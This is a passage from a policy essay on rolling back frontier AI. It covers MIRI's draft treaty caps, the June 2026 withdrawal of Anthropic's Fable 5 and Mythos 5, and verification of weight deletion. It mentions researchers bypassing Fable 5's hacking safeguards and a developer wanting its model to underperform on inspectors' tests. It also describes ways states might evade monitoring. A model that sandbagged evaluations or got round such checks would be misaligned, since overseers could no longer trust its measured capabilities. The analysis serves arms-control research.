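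Bostrom also argues that this would spread the gains more widely than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so. He expects the real difference between the two to be larger, because governments in many countries would tax the profits. The comparison is only about money, though, and a Norwegian pension fund with a few shares would have no more control over a dangerous model than it has now.

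The United States would give up less power over AI than under MacAskill's plan, but more power over property. It could still stop a product, halt the training of stronger models, or refuse to let a foreign shareholder's country buy the best systems. Foreign investors would therefore have a claim on the profits from a technology that their own governments might not be allowed to use. The Commerce Department owned no shares in Anthropic when it forced the withdrawal of June 2026, and Bostrom's model would not prevent it from doing so again.

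Bostrom expects that difficulty. He thinks a country such as China might keep its own programme even if it owned a large stake and trusted the American promises, because it would not want to depend on another country for its defence. He would spread the company's data centres over several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them if the United States broke its promises, and he mentions that a group of key-holders might be able to disable the hardware remotely. These safeguards resemble MacAskill's locks and raise the same doubts about whether they would work. Bostrom's version has the advantage that it can begin with an ordinary sale of shares, but Congress could end it by passing a law, and foreign owners would then have to rely on American courts for compensation.

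## Going back to less capable systems

A joint laboratory or a consortium would change who controls frontier AI but leave its capability intact. A state can also give up some of the capability itself. Proposals to do this have names such as "pause" and "halt", which cover steps that would require very different sacrifices from a leading state.

Under a freeze, developers keep the models they have and stop building stronger ones. This corresponds to ending the arms race in Article VI. A low training cap forbids new training above a scale that developers have already passed, so a company could not build its best model again but could keep using the copy it has. Retirement takes existing models out of use, so customers, companies and armed forces all return to weaker ones.

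Rollback begins with the low cap, and a cap without retirement closes the factory and leaves the stockpile alone.

### What navies and nuclear forces gave up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites two cases in which great powers agreed to limits lower than what they already had.

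In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of their warships and agreed to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest class. The treaty lists these ships by name, including many American ones that were still under construction, so a navy gained nothing by hurrying to finish them. The parties also gave one another inventories of their capital ships and promised to give notice before replacing any.

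START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each had to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The two governments exchanged the locations of their declared weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But START I counted warheads by the missiles and bombers that could carry them. Neither side had to destroy the warheads it removed, and many went into storage.

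Both treaties worked for years, but countries could still go back to building the weapons they had limited. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. That treaty also let the United States and Japan each turn two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the next war. Limiting one kind of ship did little to stop navies from improving in other ways, and a limit on the scale of AI training has the same weakness.

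### The caps and the chip rules

MIRI wants its agreement to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which it thinks may take decades. The central rule would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. Models older than the agreement could also receive at most 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of a finished model, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

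Developers passed the main limit of 10^24 FLOP some time ago. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows the scale at which danger begins, and because they expect a 10^24 model to be much more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will do before training it, while an inspector can estimate its training FLOP in advance.

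Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate how much computation the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the cap.

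Caps on training are hard to enforce unless somebody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. A university with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

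The figure of 16 chips is based on what an unmonitored owner could do. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limit on post-training is less secure. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in a little over ten weeks, so an owner willing to skip the required report could use the whole allowance to post-train a published model without any inspector visiting.

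Small clusters are also hard to find. The drafters think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. In an August 2025 talk, one of them explained why power use helps in finding large sites. According to Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a large town, while sixteen use only as much as a short street.

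The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, of which they would at first be the only members. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body. A challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected secret site, would also need both votes, so each government could block an inspection of itself. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen that could approve inspections by majority. The change makes the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, but it also gives both the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish and Gromyko refused to give up.

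### Why a fixed cap allows more every year

In 2024 Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that better training methods had halved the computation language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year, and MIRI uses threefold.

At that rate, a cap of *C* FLOP allows, after *t* years, the capability that took *C* × 3^*t* FLOP at the start. Four years after signature, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 81 times as much compute when the treaty was signed. To keep capability constant, the cap and the size of the largest cluster that may go unmonitored would both have to fall by two-thirds every year.

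| Years after signature | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth, in FLOP at signature | Cap that would hold capability steady | Unmonitored cluster that would hold it steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^24 | 1×10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^23 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9×10^24 | 1.1×10^23 | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 8.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^22 | 0.2 of an H100 |

By the fourth year, the cap would have fallen almost to the level at which monitoring starts, and the chip rule would have to cover home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they don't think anyone should.

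The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of roughly five to fourteen months for the halving time, so the factor of 81 over four years could be anywhere from about 11 to nearly 800. Their data end in 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so the estimate is best treated as describing past progress. The pace in 2026 could well be faster, since AI now does part of the research. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, which is close to two years of average progress.

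If the threefold rate has held since August 2025, a 10^24 run started in December 2026 could match a model that took a little over 4×10^24 back then, so the cap would already allow something like DeepSeek-R1.

Post-training can change a model's behavior using little computation, according to an article in Tech Policy Press on the American government's unpublished rules for frontier models. MIRI's limits on computation don't cover methods that involve no training, such as better prompting. A company can also run more copies of an old model as it buys more chips. The draft would let chip production continue, though the Executive Council could limit it.

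The drafters know that their cap would become less effective as training methods improved, which is the main reason they also want to ban research into better methods. The head of the technical body could lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Either government could therefore let the treaty loosen without proposing a change, by refusing to agree to a lower cap while training methods improved. START I did not have this problem, because 6,000 warheads were about as destructive in the treaty's last year as in its first.

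### The models that already exist

MIRI's draft would let companies keep running every model they had trained before the agreement, whatever its size. This would reward a developer who finished an enormous training run the week before signing. The naval treaty, by contrast, required countries to scrap ships that were still under construction.

It would also treat the two leading states unequally. The draft lists the loss of the American technological lead among its costs, but the Americans would keep the strongest models, and their rivals could not legally train anything on the same scale. A Chinese company could catch up only if better methods loosened the cap, which the draft is meant to prevent. Beijing would have good reason to demand retirement as well.

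The drafters allowed existing models to run because they judged, as of August 2025, that these "don't obviously seem capable enough" to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Scher said that banning training while allowing everything else works only if nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, and that once somebody has, what is banned has to change.

That judgement was reasonable in August 2025 but looks much weaker now. At the leading companies, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. People still direct the work, and an AI research assistant is less useful without large training runs to experiment on. But under a cap, a cheat would gain most by using such a model to develop a more efficient training method, tested in runs small enough to escape monitoring. Existing models could therefore speed up the erosion of the cap that the research ban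 is supposed to stop.

Some models may also be dangerous simply to run. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company has an interest in praising its product, but it also restricted the model to a small group of partners, which cost it sales. The drafters accept that the rules must cover inference as well as training once a model could cause catastrophe just by running or could automate much of AI development, and they add that this would need more invasive controls.

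A true rollback would then require deciding which models to retire. The problem that led the drafters to favour FLOP is smaller here, because inspectors can test a finished model. A developer that wanted to keep its model would want it to do badly on the test, so inspectors would have to run the tests themselves and try hard to bring out the model's abilities.

Inspectors would also have to know what each data centre was running. Distinguishing training from inference, which means running a finished model, is the easier part. In large training runs, groups of chips work on different examples and exchange their adjustments to the weights at every step, which takes fast connections. Groups that run a finished model hardly need to communicate. If inspectors slowed the links between groups, the site could still serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently, unless developers found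 ways to train over slow links.

Slow links would not show which model was running. To check that, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the operator's declared workloads with the approved weights and compare the results. If the operator had secretly used a stronger model, the results would not match. Scher describes the research on such methods as early-stage. As a fallback, the draft requires chips to stay switched off wherever inspectors cannot be confident about their use. But it also allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, where a government would most want to keep a retired model.

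None of these measures would work on published models. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. MIRI's drafters concede that stopping people from using such models is not feasible. The chip rule would not stop them either, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

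No agreement could return the world to capabilities below those of the best model already published. Inspectors could still keep published models off the large sites, which would limit how many copies anyone could run at once. But the best published models are only some months behind the frontier, so every new release reduces how far a rollback could go. Governments that wanted to be able to go back would have to stop the publication of strong models long before they agreed to retire any.

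### Nineteen days without two models

The closest thing to a retirement so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic, under an order from the US Commerce Department, withdrew the two models mentioned earlier.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter forbidding access by any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on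 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models were unaffected.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic called the method a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the one working exploit in the report and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

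The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw frontier models quickly. Without passing a new law, the government took two of them out of public use in an evening. This was possible because customers reach such models through the developer's own servers. The legal basis was less solid than the result suggests. Rozenshtein calls it plausible, and notes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The letter, quoted in an essay for the Harvard Law Review,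 put a licence requirement on the two models by name.

The episode is much weaker as evidence about disarmament. The order was aimed at foreigners, and its terms did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore the service in a day. No other country gave up anything, and no outsider had to check that the models were off. Washington was also trying to keep a capability away from others, which is closer to non-proliferation than to disarmament.

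*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (*Foreign Policy In Focus*, 2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is right about the flaw in the Amazon report, which older models could match. It is less clear for Mythos 5's full hacking ability, which Anthropic says no other model had. Still, the general point holds for any state that retires a model alone, because its users move to a competitor and the state loses the model's benefits without becoming safer.

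The government has kept the power it tried out in June. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the broad release waited until officials approved it in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order worked as a threat to every other developer. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. A state with such a system could retire a model quickly, but other governments could hardly rely on a power that the state uses in secret and can reverse overnight.

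### What users and industry would lose

MIRI acknowledges that its plan would mean losing benefits from better AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. Scher compared the plan with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is the size of a market and the other is the share value of one company. Scher's own rough estimate was that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the chemicals market was.

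The June withdrawal suggests that users can cope with losing the newest model for a short time. They still had Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products. But the two models had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on them yet. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a frontier model might shake confidence in the whole American industry. Retiring models that companies had built into their products for a year would be far more disruptive, and an international rollback would leave customers no competitor to turn to.

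The drafters' main reply is that people would keep the AI they already have. Chatbots would still work, companies could still develop AI for specific uses such as diagnosing disease, and there would still be a market for chips. The drafters considered destroying the chips, which would give the world much more warning of a breakout, but decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth switching off all AI chips. They answer the objection that tracking chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments by arguing that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence.

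For most users this is a strong reply, but it depends on leaving existing models alone. A rollback that retired them would take away services people already use, which governments would find much harder to defend than a ban on future models. The drafters could argue that the danger justifies the loss, since they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. But governments would have to share that fear, and the drafters wrote that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree even to a halt.

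## Deleting model weights, and how fast they could be retrained

Developers can bring a retired model back within a day because they still have its weights. Deleting the weights would make a rollback much harder to reverse if nobody had kept a copy and training a replacement took a long time. Nuclear inspectors faced a comparable problem in South Africa in the early 1990s, because the country had taken its weapons apart before any inspector saw them. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons, given them all up and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

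### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa completed its first nuclear device in 1979. By November 1989, when the government decided to stop, it had six and the uranium core of a seventh. The bombs depended on highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A single pilot plant near Pretoria raised that share to about 80 per cent for the first bomb.

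President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear bombs in writing in February 1990. According to Waldo Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge, the enrichment plant had already shut, and workers began at once to take apart the section that produced the most highly enriched uranium. They started on the bombs in July, while a retired academic audited the process. They melted down the cores and by early September 1991 had returned all the enriched uranium to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying most of the programme's secret documents.

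By then the IAEA had been checking South Africa's uranium for sixteen months. All the uranium-235 that entered the pilot plant had to come out again in the enriched uranium, in the depleted uranium left over, or in waste and losses. So inspectors who knew the other quantities could work out how much enriched uranium the plant had made and compare that amount with what South Africa declared.

South Africa's uranium figures did not balance in September 1992, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Stumpf attributed this to more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Together they held far more uranium-235 than the weapons material did, but the plant's staff had not measured their contents accurately because they regarded them as nearly worthless. A small error in measuring the cylinders could hide a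 bomb's worth of uranium or wrongly suggest that a bomb's worth was missing.

The inspectors went through many thousands of operating records to narrow the gap. They also estimated how much the plant could have produced, allowing for shutdowns and chemical losses, and compared the uranium sent to the bomb factory with what came back. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the declared amount was consistent with both the balance and the plant's capacity.

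The agency had less evidence about the bombs themselves. Inspectors matched identification numbers on surviving parts with workshop log books, but South Africa had kept no dismantling records for the first device. Kelley (2023), who was the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's staff, judges in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency was well able to trace the uranium but not to verify the construction and destruction of the weapons. This did little harm, because a bomb casing is useless without enriched uranium, and the inspectors knew where the uranium was. Even so, the agency did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

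The IAEA team also had to decide when a part counted as destroyed. One of its tests was that restoring the part could be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. Securely erased weights would pass this test because the only way to get them back is to retrain the model, but retraining gets cheaper every year.

### Why files have no balance

A uranium balance works because nobody can duplicate uranium. If a kilogram goes missing from the product, some other entry in the books must be wrong by a kilogram. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the same kind of accounting would not reveal a copied model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would cross a ten-gigabit network link in under a quarter of an hour.

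Chips allow something closer to a material balance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute accounting, in which inspectors would add up the hours that a state's declared chips were available, subtract the hours spent on work they have checked, and see whether enough remain for a forbidden training run. The method resembles the capacity check on South Africa's pilot plant. The scheme relies on chips because they are specialized and bulky, whereas data and algorithms take up little space.

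Compute accounting puts an upper bound on how many large models a state could have trained, but not on how many copies exist, because the weights from one training run can be copied to any number of data centres.

### What inspectors could confirm about a deletion

If a leading state agreed to delete one of its models, inspectors would need to know that the file they were shown was that model and not a weaker decoy. They could rerun prompts from the service's logs and compare the answers with the logged ones. Getting an exact match takes care, because computers round numbers, so the order in which chips add them can change the result. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles of this kind and think engineers can remove all of them, for example by converting the weights to whole numbers.

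The inspectors could then record the file's cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the entire file that changes completely if a single digit in the file changes. With the hash, they could recognize an exact copy anywhere without keeping the model. But a cheat could alter one weight in its last decimal place, which would change the hash and leave the model's behaviour practically the same. A different hash is therefore little evidence that the model is different.

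Li and colleagues want to add watermarks, marks hidden in a model, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that such proofs take too much computation at the scale of frontier training. Neither tool would help inspectors find a model a state was hiding.

It is easier to confirm that a particular memory has been erased. Perito and Tsudik proposed a proof of secure erasure in 2010. The inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device returns a checksum whose key is the last part of the data. Because the key arrives last, the device cannot calculate the checksum as the data comes in and discard the data. It has to store everything, which leaves no room for the memory's previous contents.

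*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven methods of this family on three small processors of the kind used in connected household devices. All were feasible, though slow processors took several seconds. The largest processor had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a trillion-weight model is more than two million times bigger. Most of the methods also depend on the device getting no outside help during the test. Newer ones time the device's replies to detect such help, but in one worked example they guarantee the erasure of only 90 per cent of the memory. None is designed to stop a forensic laboratory that has the device from recovering the data. Destroying drives full of frontier weights in an industrial shredder would be more convincing, and inspectors could watch.

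Chips would need a different check, since the state would want to keep them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether data are stored in a chip's own memory. The test times the chip as it processes the data, which would take longer if the chip had to fetch them from elsewhere. The paper presents such measurements as indicators rather than proof.

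Inspectors would also want to know that the remaining machines ran only declared models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running models in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip could then confirm that the weights in daily use were the ones inspectors had tested. Nvidia sells a version of this protection, but Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have broken it at low cost and that Nvidia does not promise that it will resist advanced physical attacks. A government that owns the building would have all the time it needs to carry one out.

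Small operations would escape most of these checks. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses that take thousands of chips over several months. They expect power sensors to miss a small deployment because its power use falls within the margin of error. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also weak against small deployments, since only a few people need to know about them. Special chips or network monitors might show that a model's weights stay encrypted except on other monitored chips, but engineers have yet to build versions secure enough to withstand a state.

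All of this could at best show that certain machines held a certain model and no longer do, not that no copy exists elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights from ever leaving a data centre and watch that data centre closely. MIRI's *Summary* of their work says this may be doable if developers can protect the weights in a small number of places.

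Inspectors might be able to verify that every copy of a model's weights was deleted if the model had been under guard since its first day of training. If a company has served the model from many sites for a year, they would have to show that no employee, contractor or intruder copied it during that time. Inspectors in South Africa could check twenty years of plant records against the uranium itself, which still existed. After weights are deleted, only logs remain, and whoever made a secret copy could have edited them.

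A hidden copy of the weights is less useful to its owner if inspectors control the chips. A small group could still run the model in secret on an unmonitored cluster of sixteen chips. To run thousands of copies at once, as an army or a large research programme would want to, the owner would need a site big enough for inspectors to find.

### Copies the state no longer controls

Some copies would survive even if the state were honest. Open weights are on computers all over the world, and the owner of unreleased weights may not know that they were stolen. A state could therefore declare in good faith that it had deleted every copy and be wrong.

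Snapshots are an easier omission to fix. Developers save the weights at intervals during training in case something breaks. In one scheme described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an inspector uses two of these snapshots to replay the training between them and check that it happened as declared. But a snapshot taken nine-tenths of the way through a run saves nine-tenths of the work of retraining, so deleting the final weights would achieve little if the snapshots kept for inspectors survived.

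South Africa's inspectors faced a similar conflict. They recommended keeping the remaining archive records for three months, in case questions came up, and then destroying them. Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before experts can analyse it thoroughly. With AI, inspectors would have to finish their questions before the snapshots were deleted, and they could not reopen the case afterwards.

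Distillation is a bigger problem because it needs only the stronger model's answers, not its weights. The resulting model is a different file with a different fingerprint and possibly a different size, so an inspector searching for the deleted model would not recognize it.

A state that deleted a model's weights but kept a year of its answers would still have good material for training a successor. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a service's prompts and answers for a month adds something like 0.01 per cent to the cost of producing them. They want operators to keep such records, at least briefly, so that inspectors can rerun a sample.

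In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). One unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

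How much Chinese developers depend on distilling American models affects what would happen if the United States alone deleted its best models. Chinese developers would keep whatever they had already learned from them. If the American official is right that distillation produces their fastest gains, they would lose the source of those gains, and the frontier might stall for a while. If distillation is only one factor, they would carry on and probably take the lead within months. The agencies that made the accusation have an interest in the first account and the developers in the second, and outsiders have little evidence for deciding between them.

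### How long retraining takes

Once the weights are really gone, the breakout time depends mainly on how quickly the state could train an equivalent model. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

T = C / (N × r × u)

T is the training time, C the computation the run requires, N the number of chips, r the top speed of each chip, and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. Baker and colleagues use a top speed of 1.98×10^15 operations per second for an H100, which it reaches with low-precision numbers. At half that speed, each chip performs about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, though ordinary training often achieves less.

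An illustrative training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 58 days on 100,000 H100s if each chip ran at 10^15 FLOP per second, and nearly six months if each ran at a third of that speed.

Better training methods shorten retraining even if the state buys no more chips. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, an equivalent run would need a ninth of the computation after two years, and 100,000 chips would finish it in about six and a half days. The rate is uncertain, so the later columns in the table below are rough.

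| H100s available | Retraining time at deletion | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58 days | 6.4 days | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 64 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 21 months | 71 days |
| 16 | 990 years | 110 years | 12 years |

Sixteen chips would need about two years even for 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft.

The figures for small clusters overstate how long retraining would take, because a cheating state could wait for better training methods before starting. A state with 1,000 chips could wait two years and seven months, then train an equivalent model in eleven months, finishing after three and a half years instead of sixteen. Someone would have to discover those methods in the meantime, so a ban on research would slow this state far more than one with 100,000 chips.

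South Africa's bombs would have taken longer to replace than deleted models. Its pilot plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978 but did not make enough for one device until the second half of 1979. An accident then stopped production until 1981, and after that the country completed less than one bomb a year. A state that melted down six such bombs but kept the plant would have needed several years to make the material again, while one that deleted six models but kept 100,000 chips could retrain them all within a year.

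The formula leaves out the computation developers spend on experiments and abandoned runs. It also leaves out the need for staff who know how to keep a huge run going, and for cleaned training data, which would take months to assemble again if developers had deleted that too. Most of these omissions make the real time longer. They matter less for retraining than for a first attempt, because a developer who has built the model once knows which settings worked and can skip most of the experiments.

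### Destroying the chips or watching them

Among the things a leading state could give up, chips are the closest match to fissile material. The fewer chips a state has, the longer it would take to retrain a model it had deleted. Similarly, South Africa did not rebuild the bombs it had dismantled because inspectors controlled the uranium. Unlike the uranium in a bomb, though, a chip can be reused to train one model after another, so inspectors have to track how a state uses its chips as well as how many it has.

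Because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, inspectors could check that the number produced equals the number in declared sites plus those destroyed, broken or lost. Scher and Thiergart prefer following the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because new techniques may let many small sites train a model together.

Consumer hardware could cause the same kind of problem for inspectors as depleted uranium did in South Africa. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s of the same generation, and nobody keeps a register of gaming cards. The cards have so many owners that a state would struggle to gather enough for a frontier training run, but they still leave a margin of error that no inspector could remove.

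Once governments had counted the chips, they would have to choose between destroying them and leaving them in place under inspection. Nuclear inspectors have seen both approaches. South Africa dismantled its enrichment plant but kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium and went on using it to make medical isotopes while the IAEA checked the stock. Libya gave up a failing weapons programme in 2003, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas. Kelley attributes the difference to trust and to pressure from other governments, because IAEA rules would allow either country to hold weapons-grade uranium under safeguards.

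The argument for destroying chips is that inspection offers no protection once a government expels the inspectors. The government would still have its chips and could begin the 58 days of retraining that evening. If it had destroyed them, it would first have to make or buy new ones, which takes much longer and is hard to hide. Inspectors could also verify the destruction easily, since each chip has a serial number and nobody can copy it.

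MIRI's drafters still chose monitoring, because they did not think the extra warning was clearly worth switching off all AI chips. Monitoring can also start sooner. MIRI's summary suggests that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with existing technology, if governments gave them access to the buildings.

The drafters' choice looks right as a starting point, because destroying chips once delays retraining for less time than it seems to. If a state destroyed 90,000 of its 100,000 chips, its retraining time would rise from 58 days to 19 months. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, that time would fall back to 58 days in about two years. The state would by then have lost most of its capacity to run any AI.

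Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can run models but cannot train them, which would let a state keep its AI services while giving up its ability to retrain. MIRI cautions that the inference chips already on sale would not be enough, because a determined government might still train on them, if inefficiently. Designers would have to deliberately prevent training. Baker and colleagues add an emergency measure that stops short of destruction, in which inspectors who suspect a violation could demand that a site be switched off while they investigate. A shutdown would be expensive for the owner but reversible.

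Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme can prevent a fixed level of capability indefinitely, since chips and methods both improve. They see verification as a way to delay the spread of new abilities until defences are ready. Governments that wanted a longer delay could start with monitoring and agree on a minimum retraining time. They would then have to destroy or convert chips whenever the estimated retraining time fell below that minimum. If the minimum were 58 days and training efficiency tripled every year, they would lose two-thirds of their remaining chips each year. Few governments would accept that for long, so the minimum would hold only if they also stopped research that reduces the computation needed for training.

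## Whether the knowledge can be surrendered

A lasting rollback therefore depends on what people know as well as on what they own. In the nuclear debate, most people think knowledge rules out disarmament, because governments can dismantle bombs but cannot make the world forget how to build them. A group of American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". The Nation's *Reaching Zero* describes an "irreversible pressure of availability" behind the fear that a few new nuclear states will lead to many more.

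### Bombs that were hard to copy

The best argument against this view is in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of social collapse. But they argue that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which dies out when nobody practises it or passes it on. After perhaps two generations without design work, a state would have to reinvent the bomb, even if it still had all the drawings.

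Their evidence begins at Los Alamos. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. In 1943 the physicists knew most of the nuclear physics they needed, but they had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without bubbles and fire many detonators at the same instant.

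Later projects had an easier start but still struggled. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Officials asked Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader, why he wanted as many as seventy people, and he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. In 1944 planners expected the postwar atomic research establishment to have fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000. The British could not cast the explosive blocks in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

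Pakistan reportedly received the design of a successfully tested Chinese warhead, but still took several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies. When the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991, after about fifteen years, Iraq still had no practical weapon design. An Israeli air raid had destroyed one of its reactors in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a lack of skilled staff.

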